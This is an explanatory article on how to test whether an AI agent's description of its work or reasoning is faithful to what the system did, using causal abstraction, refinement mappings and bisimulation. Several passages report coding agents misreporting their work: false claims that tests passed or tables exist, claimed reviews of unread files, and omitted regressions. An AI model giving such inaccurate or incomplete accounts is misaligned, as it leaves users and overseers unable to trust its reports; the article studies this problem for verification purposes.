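# Checking whether an AI agent's description of its own behaviour matches what the system actually does

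## What it means for an account of an agent to be faithful

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or placing orders. In most current agents, a language model (a neural network trained on text) chooses the actions. The model generates text, and the program around it turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Few people read the whole sequence of actions. Most instead read a description of it, often written by the agent itself, such as "I fixed the login bug and all tests pass".

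An *account* of an agent is any high-level, human-readable description of what the agent did, can do or computes, whoever or whatever wrote it. The *low-level system* is what the account describes, in full detail. An account is *faithful* when it is true of the low-level system. Before anyone can check this, someone has to specify what the account's words stand for in the low-level system, because the two don't share a vocabulary. For example, no line in a log of commands is labelled "fixed", and no number inside a neural network is labelled "because it was cheaper".

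The question is urgent now because agents work for long stretches without anyone watching each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long their tasks would take a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the figure at about a working week, doubling about every 3.6 months. That article is a news report on the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. After such a long task, a developer relies mostly on the agent's closing report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

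### One agent at several levels

Yang and colleagues describe a case from the logs of real coding sessions. A user's program kept failing because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating them and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program needs them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at its routine again only after the user objected, and found that it discarded every chunk of SQL commands because each one began with a comment.

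We can describe this episode on at least three levels. The highest is the sentence in the report. The next consists of the tool calls, the individual requests through which an agent acts (open this file, replace these lines, run this command), and whatever each of them changed. The third consists of the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it turns the text it receives into the next piece of text. There are lower levels too, since a tool call is shorthand for a great many processor instructions. Computer scientists often describe the same program at several levels. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of the recipe, and Adam with a particular step size is more specific still. All three can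 be correct descriptions of the same program.

A few terms apply at every level. A *state* is the condition of the system at one moment, such as the contents of every file or the value of every activation. An *action* takes the system from one state to the next. The *execution record*, which engineers often call a trace, is the stored sequence of tool calls, outputs and state changes from one run. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system while the other parts keep working by their usual rules. Examples include deleting a line of code to see whether a test then fails, and overwriting a few activations halfway through a computation to see whether the answer changes.

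An agent's history and its present state are easy to confuse. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) uses a logical language that distinguishes them, in which a "situation" is a possible history of actions and a "fluent" is a condition whose truth can differ from one history to another, such as whether a door is open. For a coding agent, "I ran the program" is about the history and "the program works" is about the present state. The first can be true without supporting the second. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases. The agent had run versions of that program, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

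### Three kinds of account

Some accounts describe what the agent did in one finished run, so the evidence already exists in the execution record and in the state the run left behind. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a deliberately narrow test of such accounts. They check whether the agent's final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The test requires no theory of the agent's intentions. It also does not depend on the quality of the work, because an agent can describe a failed task accurately or a successful one falsely.

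Other accounts concern what the agent can or would do, and a single run is not enough to check them. Banihashemi and colleagues model a delivery agent whose high-level description includes the rule that priority shipments cannot go by route B. The detailed description has no priority shipments, but it bars the agent from driving to one junction on route B in bad weather or with an express parcel, and a definition makes "priority" stand for exactly those two conditions. To check that the high-level rule is faithful, one must know something about every journey the agent could make, which calls for a proof or for tests over many situations.

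Other accounts explain why the agent acted as it did, or how the network computed its answer. Such an account could be false even if every prediction about the output came true, because different processes can produce the same output. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give the example of sorting algorithms, which can return the same sorted list for every input but reach it by quite different routes. With this counterexample, which seems decisive, they reject the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that assumption beneath many existing tests of explanations.

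A network can hold information that it does not use, so looking inside it is not enough to show that an account of its behaviour is faithful. Lyu and colleagues point out that a translation model may encode the grammatical structure of a sentence without using that structure when it translates. To find out whether the model uses it, one has to intervene by changing the encoded information and see whether the translation changes.

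The same division applies to language models' descriptions of themselves. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these by their object (internal mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty, or the effect of training on the weights) and by whether they compare two cases or state a general property. "I would refuse this request but not that one" compares two cases of behaviour, while "My accuracy on maths questions is about 70%" states a general property. The scheme reasonably omits descriptions of finished work, since further questioning of the model cannot establish what has already happened to a file.

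A single sentence often mixes these kinds of claim. The database agent correctly reported that it had added certain calls. By using the word "ensures", it also made a prediction about every later start of the server, and that prediction was wrong at the first such start.

### Faithful, plausible, complete

Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation would leave the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's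 weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If one instead asked people how they would decide the case and presented their answer as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model.

An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment. Suppose a system "explains" a model's predictions by highlighting parts of the input. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words; when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, because the bad ones come with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with what the model relied on.

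From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This strict rule works well for accounts of a network's computation, but it should be loosened somewhat for accounts of finished work, where a developer can check the execution record to see whether the agent ran the tests. Even then, the developer should not judge the report by how it reads. The temptation to do so is strong with language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that training optimises these models for coherent and helpful answers and that they tend to agree with the user. They also cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

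A faithful account can still leave out something important. Lyu and colleagues call an explanation complete if it covers all the factors relevant to the prediction, and the same idea applies to an agent's report of its work. Smyth and colleagues gave agents a set of files to review and looked at the runs in which an agent had not touched every file. Some agents admitted the gap, and some falsely claimed a full review. Others said nothing about coverage, so every sentence in their reports could be true and the reader could still believe that the agent had looked at everything. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the silence as misleading. Similarly, in *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report left out four regressions (things that had got worse) that the model had recorded for the version it delivered.

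Whether an account is complete depends on what the reader asked. If it had to mention everything, only a printout of the weights would pass. The agents' failure to mention unread files counts against them partly because their instructions had asked them to say how they scoped the review. Extra detail can also mislead. Philosophers of causation use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, saying that the bird pecked because it was crimson is true in a way, but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet.

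### Under which mapping, and over what range

An account's *mapping* is the rule that assigns low-level states and action sequences to each of its terms. A true account can become false under a different mapping, even if the system hasn't changed. The database agent's report that "tables exist" was correct if the phrase stands for "the start-up code now contains a call to the table-creating routine", but wrong if it stands for "after a restart, the database contains the tables". The user obviously meant the second, but the wording doesn't specify it. Yang and colleagues require evidence to match the claim's "object, conditions, and state". For the delivery agent, Banihashemi and colleagues use a formal refinement mapping to define "delivered" as meaning that the agent has unloaded the shipment and has a signature for it.

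Inside a network the mapping does even more of the work. Geiger and colleagues take a small network that receives four numbers and reports whether two pairs are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or both differ. The account is that the network first decides whether pair one matches, then whether pair two does, and then compares the verdicts. No unit in the network is labelled "pair one matches". Two units do, however, compute

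$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),$$

and these are equal exactly when $x_1=x_2$. So the mapping reads "pair one matches" as $h_1=h_2$, and does the same for pair two with the next two units, $h_3$ and $h_4$. Now there is something to test. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1 both pairs match and the answer is yes. Intervene on the account by declaring that pair two does not match, and the predicted answer becomes no. Intervene on the network by setting $h_3$ to 1 and leaving $h_4$ at 0, and its answer becomes no as well.

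A claim of faithfulness has to name the class of mappings it allows, because an account can hold under one class and fail under a narrower one. If hardly anything constrains the mapping, almost any object can count as running almost any program, as the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued against simple theories of physical computation. But too narrow a class can miss structure that is there. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers studying a network that had learned the pair-matching task from examples found no group of units that played the part of "pair one matches", but they found something that did after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations.

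A claim that an account is faithful has to specify the situations it covers. An account loses information by simplifying, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it will always differ from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an account is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful without qualification. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) express the degree of faithfulness as a number that depends on three choices: how to measure the distance between what the account predicts and what the system does, what probability to give each intervention, and how to summarise the distances.

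They illustrate it with a system that adds whole numbers and an account that describes it as adding only multiples of ten. The mapping between the two in effect rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 13 the account is right, because it predicts 10 + 10 = 20 and the true sum, 25, rounds down to 20. For 17 + 18 it predicts 20 again, but the true sum, 35, rounds down to 30. If every last digit is equally likely, the average error is 4.5. If the inputs only ever end in 0 to 4, the error is zero. The worst-case error is 10. No single figure is the correct one, because the error depends on which inputs are considered and on whether one takes the average or the worst case.

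An explanation of a language model's behaviour can hold for a narrower range of inputs than it appears to. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma from the input can change a model's output, and that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. An explanation that passed its test on one wording may not hold for another that a person would call identical.

This suggests an order of work. The evaluator writes the mapping before looking at any results, so that nobody can adjust the meaning of the words to fit what happened. For example, "tables exist" means that the database contains them after a restart. The evaluator next chooses the condition the account must meet, which could be that it holds for this one run, for every run the agent could make, or under interventions on the agent's parts as well. They then check that condition against the execution record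 or the network, and only after that decide what the result shows. If the user's restart had gone through without errors, it would have shown that the tables existed on that machine after that start. Another test would have been needed to show whether the routine could also create them in an empty database elsewhere.

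## Translating an account into the terms of the low-level system

Writing a mapping requires two descriptions of the agent, one coarse and one detailed. The delivery agent from Banihashemi and colleagues is small enough to go through in full.

### The delivery agent in two vocabularies

Both descriptions use the situation calculus, the logical language of histories and fluents introduced above. In this language only actions change anything. $S_0$ is the starting situation, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. Each action has a *precondition*, which specifies when the agent can perform it. Each fluent has a *successor state axiom*, which specifies exactly when the fluent holds after an action. For the fluent "delivered" the axiom is

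$$\mathit{Delivered}(x,\,do(a,s)) \;\equiv\; a=\mathit{deliver}(x)\;\lor\;\mathit{Delivered}(x,s).$$

In words, shipment $x$ counts as delivered after action $a$ exactly when $a$ was the delivery of $x$ or $x$ already counted as delivered. The axiom covers every action, so we don't need to state separately that driving down a road leaves a delivered shipment delivered.

At the high level, shipment 123 starts at a warehouse and has to reach a cafe. Route A runs from the warehouse to a junction called L2, and routes B and C run from L2 to the cafe. The agent has two actions. It can take a shipment along a route (*takeRoute*) if the shipment is at the start of that route, except that priority shipments can't use route B. It can hand a shipment over (*deliver*) once the shipment is at its destination.

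The low-level description has more places and includes individual roads, which may be closed. The agent drives one road at a time (*takeRoad*), unloads (*unload*), and can get a signature (*getSignature*) only after unloading. It can't drive to junction L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment. At the start, the weather is fine, one road is closed, and shipment 123 is express.

The refinement mapping gives every high-level action a program built from low-level actions, and every high-level fluent a low-level formula:

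| High-level term | Low-level meaning |
|---|---|
| *takeRoute* by route A, from $o$ to $d$ | take any road from $o$ to L1, then any road from L1 to $d$ |
| *takeRoute* by route B, from $o$ to $d$ | the same, through L3 |
| *takeRoute* by route C, from $o$ to $d$ | the same, through L4 |
| *deliver* | *unload*, then *getSignature* |
| *Delivered* | *Unloaded* and *Signed* |
| *Priority* | *BadWeather* or *Express* |
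| a shipment's location and destination; which places a route connects | the matching low-level conditions, unchanged |

The mapping leaves the choice of road open, so one *takeRoute* can correspond to several different drives.

A longer statement can be translated one term at a time. The plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" becomes four drives (warehouse to L1, L1 to L2, L2 to L4, L4 to the cafe), then unloading, then a signature. "Shipment 123 is delivered" becomes "shipment 123 is unloaded and signed for", which someone can check in a log. If the agent left the parcel on the counter without getting a signature, the statement would be false, even though many people would call that a delivery.

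### True under the mapping, and still misleading

Under the mapping, bad weather alone is enough to make "this is a priority shipment" true, whereas most people would take the sentence to mean that somebody decided the shipment was urgent, and perhaps paid extra. A parcel sent by the slowest and cheapest service therefore becomes a priority shipment in a storm, like every other parcel, and stops being one when the storm passes.

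Suppose the agent tells a customer, "I couldn't use route B, since yours was a priority shipment." In a storm this is faithful, but the customer may well conclude that they were charged for express handling. A manager's monthly count of priority shipments would also partly reflect the number of days with bad weather.

A proof would not catch a misleading name. Proving something about priority shipments starts with replacing the word "priority" with its formula, so the proof would work equally well if the fluent were called "blue". The wording has to be fixed instead, either by choosing a clumsier but more accurate name, such as "barred from L3", or by stating the two conditions separately so that the reader learns which one applied. At a minimum, the account should include the definition.

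"Delivered" has a subtler version of the same problem. Once a shipment is unloaded and signed for, no action in the example makes either condition false again, and the precondition of *takeRoad* doesn't require that the shipment is still waiting for delivery. So if the map had an open road leading away from the cafe, the agent could collect the signature and drive off with the parcel, and the parcel would still count as delivered. This is harmless in an example built to illustrate proofs. But a reader could misunderstand an agent's claim that it "backed up" some files in the same way, by assuming that a backup exists now when the claim means only that one once existed.

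### False proofs

The shipment mapping defines a high-level word in low-level terms. One can also start from the detailed description and simplify it by merging words. Researchers in automated theorem proving tried this from about 1980, hoping to prove a simplified version of a theorem first and use that proof as a guide to the real one.

David Plaisted, who proposed perhaps the first general theory of such simplifications, noticed that they can lead to conclusions that the original facts don't support. He called this the "false proof" problem. For example, suppose Japanese cars are reliable and European cars are fast. If we rename both kinds "foreign cars", the facts become "foreign cars are reliable" and "foreign cars are fast", and it follows that European cars are reliable.

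Merging can also produce a contradiction. "This car is Japanese and not European" becomes "this car is foreign and not foreign", and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. In *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) proved that every abstraction that keeps all provable statements provable will make some consistent set of facts inconsistent. Nearly all the abstractions then in use were of this kind. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought that a contradictory description of a state caused no problems, and Giunchiglia and Walsh agree that a flawed abstract proof can still be a useful guide if someone then checks it against the detailed facts. A reader who only sees the abstract account can't make that check.

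*Preserving Consistency Across Abstraction Mappings* (Tenenberg, 1987) proposed a remedy, which is to merge the words but discard every statement that tells the merged things apart. Levy's *Irrelevance in Problem Solving* gives an example in which "sports car" and "family car" both become "car". The rules that sports cars are vehicles and that family cars are vehicles combine into "cars are vehicles". The method discards the rule that sports cars need high-risk insurance, because it isn't true of family cars, and also the rule that no family car is a sports car. The remaining rules are safe, but they can't be used to answer a question about insurance.

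In Tenenberg's scheme, the merged word applies to anything that one of the old words applied to. A refinement mapping can make that meaning explicit from the start. If we define "foreign car" as "Japanese or European car", then "foreign cars are reliable" translates to "Japanese cars and European cars are reliable", and the detailed facts support only half of that. "Priority" is also a merged word. The rule that priority shipments can't use route B still holds after translation, because it is true both for express shipments and for bad weather. A rule that priority shipments cost the sender more would fail, because it would be true only for express shipments.

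Readers can easily make this mistake with summaries of agents' work. If an agent lists both the emails it answered and those it archived as "handled", a reader who sees that several handled emails got a reply may assume that they all did.

### Who writes the mapping, and at what grain

In the framework of Banihashemi and colleagues, a person writes the mapping and picks terms that mean something to the people who will use them. The researchers contrast this with model checking, in which software explores a system's possible states to see whether a property holds. In model checking, the software often builds the abstraction itself by grouping states that are equivalent for that property. These groups can work well in a proof without matching any word a customer or manager would use.

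A low-level system has many possible abstractions, each useful for a different purpose, so no one grain is uniquely correct. A grain is wrong, however, if two ways of carrying out the same high-level action can leave different high-level conditions true. Suppose *deliver* could also mean leaving the parcel on the doorstep, and the high-level vocabulary included "signed for". Nobody could then tell from *deliver* alone whether there was a signature.

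Banihashemi and colleagues offer two repairs. The first is to make the conditions coarser, by dropping "signed for" and defining "delivered" so that it holds in both cases. The second is to split the action into "hand over" and "leave on doorstep". The choice depends on whether anyone will need the signature, which is more a question about the readers than the system. This is a good reason to expect, as Banihashemi and colleagues do, that a human designer will stay involved even if software does much of the work.

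### Abstractions written by language models

Writing abstractions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They gave it a detailed planning domain (a formal list of actions with their preconditions and effects), one problem in that domain, a short description in English, and a purpose for the abstraction, such as "abstract over the detailed steps of logging in". The model had to produce a simpler domain and a matching simpler problem.

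The prompts told the model to act as an expert in the planning language and to reason first about the domain, then about the problem. For the easier kinds of abstraction, instructions with at most a few example fragments were enough. For the harder kinds, the prompt included a complete worked example on a different topic, with reasons for each choice. One program then checked the output for syntax errors, and another tried to find a plan with it. Human experts then compared the output with an engineer's abstraction and scored how much of the required merging and removal the model got right. The model attempted each domain five times, and the averages below weight all domains equally.

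| Kind of abstraction | Example | Domains | Average score | Range across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a detail | ignore a hotel room's view | 10 | 99.7% | 97–100% |
| Merging alternatives (with a worked example) | booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes booking accommodation | 8 | 97.3% | 87–100% |
| Merging a sequence | entering a username, then a password, becomes logging in | 11 | 80.1% | 48–100% |
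| Merging alternative sequences | teaching in a lecture hall or online, each with its own set-up step, becomes teaching | 6 | 60.8% | 44–70% |

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging their conditions. In some runs it also chose the wrong word or the wrong level of detail. It merged "cook" and "order food" into "eat", although someone can order food and never eat it. It combined picking up and delivering an order into one action where the experts expected two. Its written justifications for the harder abstractions sometimes didn't match the domains it had produced, so the justifications were themselves unfaithful.

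These scores measure how closely the output resembled a good abstraction, which is weaker than faithfulness. The experiment did not ask the model for a mapping, and nobody formally verified the results. One cooking domain shows why the mapping matters. The task was to reduce the steps wash, chop, marinate and grill to "prepare" and "cook". The experts would accept "prepare" with or without marinating, but until someone chooses one definition, "the food is prepared" is neither definitely true nor definitely false of food that is chopped and not yet marinated.

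In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) had models write the mapping as well. Their abstractions consist of yes-or-no conditions and counts. For a robot that moves balls between rooms, GPT-5.2 defined the number of balls still to move as the number of balls that have a target room and are not in it, so a ball in the robot's gripper still counts.

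Once the mapping is explicit, software can test it. Cui and colleagues' program solves the abstract problem, turns each abstract step into a concrete one on a practice problem, and compares the two levels after every step. It reports any mismatch to the model, which can revise its work up to ten times. The team then tried the finished abstractions on ten new problems in each of seven domains. With this feedback, GPT-5.2's abstractions solved 61% of the problems on average, against 23% without it. They solved every problem in three domains and none in two. Abstractions from Qwen-3, the weakest of the four models, solved 7% even with feedback.

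In one of the domains where every model failed, an agent walks down a one-way corridor and collects spanners. GPT-5.2 kept proposing the action "walk to a spanner". This is a sensible abstraction, but the walk can take several steps, and the set-up allowed each abstract action to stand for only one concrete action. The shipment mapping would have broken the same rule, since *takeRoute* stands for two drives. GPT-5.2 also often treated the one-way links as two-way, which was a real misreading of the low-level system. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a correct abstraction, since it looks for errors only on the practice problems.

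*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, a game-playing agent that uses an executable mapping between high-level conditions and the raw state of the game. A language model writes the high-level actions and conditions, plus a short program for each condition that takes the raw state and returns true or false. Ahmed and colleagues found that the prompt had to include simple examples, such as an action "eat" that changes "not eaten" to "eaten", to keep the abstractions "neither too granular nor too coarse".

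The same format would suit work reports. The claim "Tables exist" could become a short program that restarts the server and queries the database. A model that writes both the claim and the test can make the same mistake in each, and the claim will then pass. In a game, such a mistake usually shows because the agent fails to finish the level. Office work often has no such signal, so someone other than the reporting agent should write the mapping, or at least read it.

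## Which formal condition to require, and what each guarantees

Once a mapping defines what the account's words refer to, the evaluator must decide how closely the account and the low-level system have to agree. The evaluator could require only that both allow the same sequences of actions, or also that both offer the same choices at each step. Stricter conditions take more work to prove, so it helps to know which claims each one supports.

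### Same sequences, different choices

The weakest of the usual conditions is *trace equivalence*, which requires two systems to have exactly the same traces. In this field, a *trace* is a sequence of actions that a system could perform from its starting state. It lists only the names of the actions, so it contains less than an execution record.

Suppose a customer-service agent opens a complaint ($a$) and then either refunds the customer ($b$) or sends a replacement ($c$). A rival agent has two complaint forms, one that can only lead to a refund and one that can only lead to a replacement, and it picks the form at the start. With a semicolon for "then" and a bar for "or", the two agents are

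$$\text{late chooser: } a;(b\mid c) \qquad\qquad \text{early chooser: } (a;b)\mid(a;c).$$

Both have the same traces: the empty sequence, $a$, $ab$ and $ac$. Logs that record only action names therefore can't distinguish them, however many are collected. But the description "after opening a complaint, the agent can still choose" is true only of the late chooser. A customer who phones at that point to ask for a refund may sway the late chooser, but can't sway an early chooser that has already picked the replacement form.

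*Simulation* is a stronger condition that works in one direction. System X simulates system Y if we can pair their states, beginning with the two starting states, so that whenever Y takes a step from a paired state, X can take a step of the same name from the matching state, and the resulting states are also a pair. The late chooser simulates the early chooser, since it can still issue a refund after the early chooser opens a refund-only complaint. The early chooser does not simulate the late chooser, because whichever form it picks, it can match only one of the two steps the late chooser might take next.

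If an account simulates the system it describes, everything the system does appears in the account, so the system can't do anything the account rules out. The account may still allow things the system can't do.

*Bisimulation* requires a single pairing of states that works in both directions, which is stricter than requiring each system to simulate the other. For example, suppose one agent can always issue a refund after opening a complaint, while a faulty copy sometimes opens the complaint and then gets stuck. The reliable agent can match everything the faulty one does, and the faulty agent can match the reliable one by opening the complaint in the way that works. Each therefore simulates the other, but they are not bisimilar, because the stuck state would need a partner that is also stuck, and the reliable agent is never stuck right after opening a complaint.

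Trace equivalence is a "linear-time" comparison, which considers only possible executions, while bisimulation is a "branching-time" comparison, which also considers where choices are made during an execution. *Branching Time and Abstraction* credits the standard version of trace equivalence to Tony Hoare and that of bisimulation to Robin Milner and David Park, all around 1980. The course notes *Testing of Reactive Systems* prove that bisimilar systems always have the same traces. They also prove that systems with the same traces are bisimilar if they are *deterministic*, meaning that the current state and the name of the action determine the next state. Each trace then leads to just one state in each system, and pairing the states reached by the same trace gives a bisimulation.

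The difference can still matter for software, even though much of it is deterministic, because an account can make a deterministic system look nondeterministic by giving two different steps the same name. The early chooser's log might distinguish "open refund form" from "open replacement form", and the ambiguity appears only when the account calls both "open complaint".

### Where the one-way condition comes from

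Researchers in program verification usually require that a program do only what its specification permits, but not that it do everything the specification permits. According to Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, a detailed specification implements an abstract one if the abstract one allows every externally visible behaviour that the detailed one allows. Behaviours are awkward to reason about because they can be infinitely long. Abadi and Lamport therefore look for a function that maps each detailed state to an abstract state, such that every detailed step becomes either an abstract step or no change. Most of the proof can then be done one step at a time.

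They call this function a refinement mapping. It maps low-level states to high-level states. The shipment mapping starts from high-level words instead, but it has much the same effect, because once "delivered" has a low-level formula, every low-level state determines whether "delivered" is true.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a system that reads numbers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. The abstract version stores a count and a total, and the detailed version stores the whole list. Just after an output, the mapping from the detailed version to the abstract one sets the count to the length of the list and the total to its sum. While a new number is waiting for its output, the mapping leaves that number out of both.

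Sometimes a correct implementation has no refinement mapping. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten arbitrary values in turn. The abstract specification chooses all ten before it displays any, and the detailed one chooses each value as it displays it. The visible behaviours are identical, but nothing in the detailed state determines the values still to come. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding a *prophecy variable*, an extra component of the state that predicts later choices without affecting the visible behaviour. They proved that, under three technical conditions, adding prophecy variables and variables that record the past always makes a mapping possible. Manolios later proved that, in a branching-time version of the theory, a mapping always exists, even without those conditions.

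Ignoring when a choice happened is right for a display, but may not be for an account of an agent. A recruitment agent that weighs candidates as it reads their applications could have the same visible behaviour as one that settled on its shortlist before opening any of them. If a rejected candidate asks whether the agent considered their application, answering requires a condition that compares choices, not just visible behaviour.

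### Bisimulation under a mapping

Banihashemi and colleagues use a version of bisimulation that compares *models* and lets one high-level action correspond to a low-level program. A theory usually leaves some facts open, and a model is one complete way of settling them, together with every situation that could follow. The high-level shipment theory doesn't specify whether shipment 123 is a priority shipment, so the shipment has priority in some of its models and not in others.

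Let $M_h$ be a model of the high-level theory, $M_l$ a model of the low-level theory, and $m$ the refinement mapping. An *m-bisimulation* is a relation that pairs situations in $M_h$ with situations in $M_l$ and satisfies three clauses for every pair $(s_h, s_l)$:

1. Each high-level fluent $F$ is true in $s_h$ exactly when its translation $m(F)$ is true in $s_l$.
2. If a high-level action $A$ is possible in $s_h$ and leads to $s_h'$, then the program $m(A)$ has a run from $s_l$ that ends in some $s_l'$ paired with $s_h'$.
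3. If $m(A)$ has a run from $s_l$ that ends in $s_l'$, then $A$ is possible in $s_h$ and leads to some $s_h'$ paired with $s_l'$.

The models are m-bisimilar, written $M_h \sim_m M_l$, if such a relation pairs their starting situations. They then agree on which sequences of high-level actions the agent can carry out, and on which high-level conditions hold after each sequence.

In the shipment example, the starting situations form a pair, with the shipment at the warehouse in both. The high-level agent can take route A to junction L2, and the low-level agent can reach L2 by driving two roads, so the resulting situations also form a pair. The low-level situation halfway along, at L1, has no partner because the definition compares the two levels only when a high-level action has finished.

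An account can therefore pass while missing something serious that happens in the middle of an action. Suppose an agent has an action called "migrate", during which it deletes a customer database and then restores it from a backup. An account that entails "the database exists at all times" could still satisfy all three clauses. Whoever writes the mapping would have to split "migrate" into smaller actions to expose the deletion.

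### Sound and complete abstractions

A single pair of models isn't enough, because each theory may have many. Write $\mathcal{D}_h$ for the high-level theory and $\mathcal{D}_l$ for the low-level theory, including the rules for running low-level programs. Banihashemi and colleagues define two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sound:}\quad & \text{for every model } M_l \text{ of } \mathcal{D}_l \text{ there is a model } M_h \text{ of } \mathcal{D}_h \text{ with } M_h \sim_m M_l;\\
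\text{complete:}\quad & \text{for every model } M_h \text{ of } \mathcal{D}_h \text{ there is a model } M_l \text{ of } \mathcal{D}_l \text{ with } M_l \sim_m M_h.
\end{aligned}$$

A sound account allows every case that the low-level theory allows, and a complete account excludes every case that the low-level theory excludes.

Soundness lets a reader trust what the account entails. Let $\alpha$ be a sequence of high-level actions and $\phi$ a high-level condition. Then

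$$\mathcal{D}_h \models \mathit{Executable}(do(\alpha,S_0)) \land \phi[do(\alpha,S_0)]
\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;
\mathcal{D}_l \models \exists s\,\bigl(Do(m(\alpha),S_0,s) \land m(\phi)[s]\bigr),$$

where $\models$ means "entails" and $Do(m(\alpha),S_0,s)$ means that some run of the translated sequence leads from the start to $s$. In words, if the account entails that the agent can carry out $\alpha$ and that $\phi$ will then hold, the low-level theory entails that some way of carrying out $\alpha$ exists and makes the translation of $\phi$ true. The proof is short. Take any low-level model. Soundness gives it a high-level partner, $\alpha$ works in that partner because it works in every model of the account, and m-bisimilar models agree.

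Completeness guarantees the converse. If the low-level theory entails that some way of carrying out $\alpha$ achieves the condition, the account entails it too.

If an account is sound, anything possible under the low-level theory is also possible under the account. Equivalently, anything the account rules out is also ruled out by the low-level theory. If an account is complete, the converse holds, so anything possible under the account is also possible under the low-level theory.

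Soundness also implies that all completed runs of the same high-level plan agree on every high-level condition, so if some way of carrying out $\alpha$ achieves the goal, every completed run does. An agent can work out the details of each action separately, without ever having to redo an earlier one. However, the right details may depend on facts that the low-level theory does not settle. For example, if the theory entails that one of two roads is open but not which one, a route exists in every model, but no single list of roads works in all of them.

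### Route A, then route B

The high-level shipment theory is sound but not complete. Both it and the low-level theory entail that the agent can take route A, take route C and deliver. The high-level theory doesn't specify whether the shipment is a priority, so it also allows for the plan "take route A, take route B, deliver". In the low-level theory the shipment is express, which rules out junction L3, so the agent can't carry out that plan. The high-level theory is incomplete because every high-level model in which the shipment isn't a priority has no corresponding low-level model.

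This gap is harmless to someone who acts only on plans that can be proved from the account to work, but it misleads anyone who asks what might happen next. When the shipment reaches L2, routes B and C are both possible according to the account, although route B is actually impossible.

Banihashemi and colleagues repair the theory by adding that shipment 123 is a priority shipment and by fully specifying which routes connect which places. The full specification is necessary because the original theory lists three connections without ruling out others. More generally, a sound account is also complete if its description of the starting situation settles every high-level question and the low-level theory is consistent. For a restricted class of mappings, *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes a sound and complete high-level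 theory directly from the low-level one.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Banihashemi and colleagues illustrate it with two small theories that use the same symbols, so the mapping sends each symbol to itself:

| | High-level theory | Low-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| Action $A$ is possible | always | always |
| Action $B$ is possible | never | when $R$ is true |
| $P$ | becomes true after $A$ | becomes true after $A$ |
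| $Q$ | never changes | never changes |
| $R$ | never changes | becomes true if $A$ happens while $Q$ is true |
| At the start | $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are false | $P$ and $R$ are false; $Q$ is unspecified |

For example, let $A$ be installing a software package, $P$ "the package is installed", $Q$ "the package contains malicious code", $R$ "malicious code is running" and $B$ sending private files to a stranger. The high-level theory assumes that the package is clean. It is complete because its only model has a low-level partner, the one in which $Q$ is false. But the low-level theory has another model, in which $Q$ is true, installing the package starts the malicious code, and the agent can then send the files. The high-level theory wrongly rules this out. If an agent relies on this theory to report "this installation can't leak your files", its report is accurate only if the package is clean.

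### False proofs and false alarms

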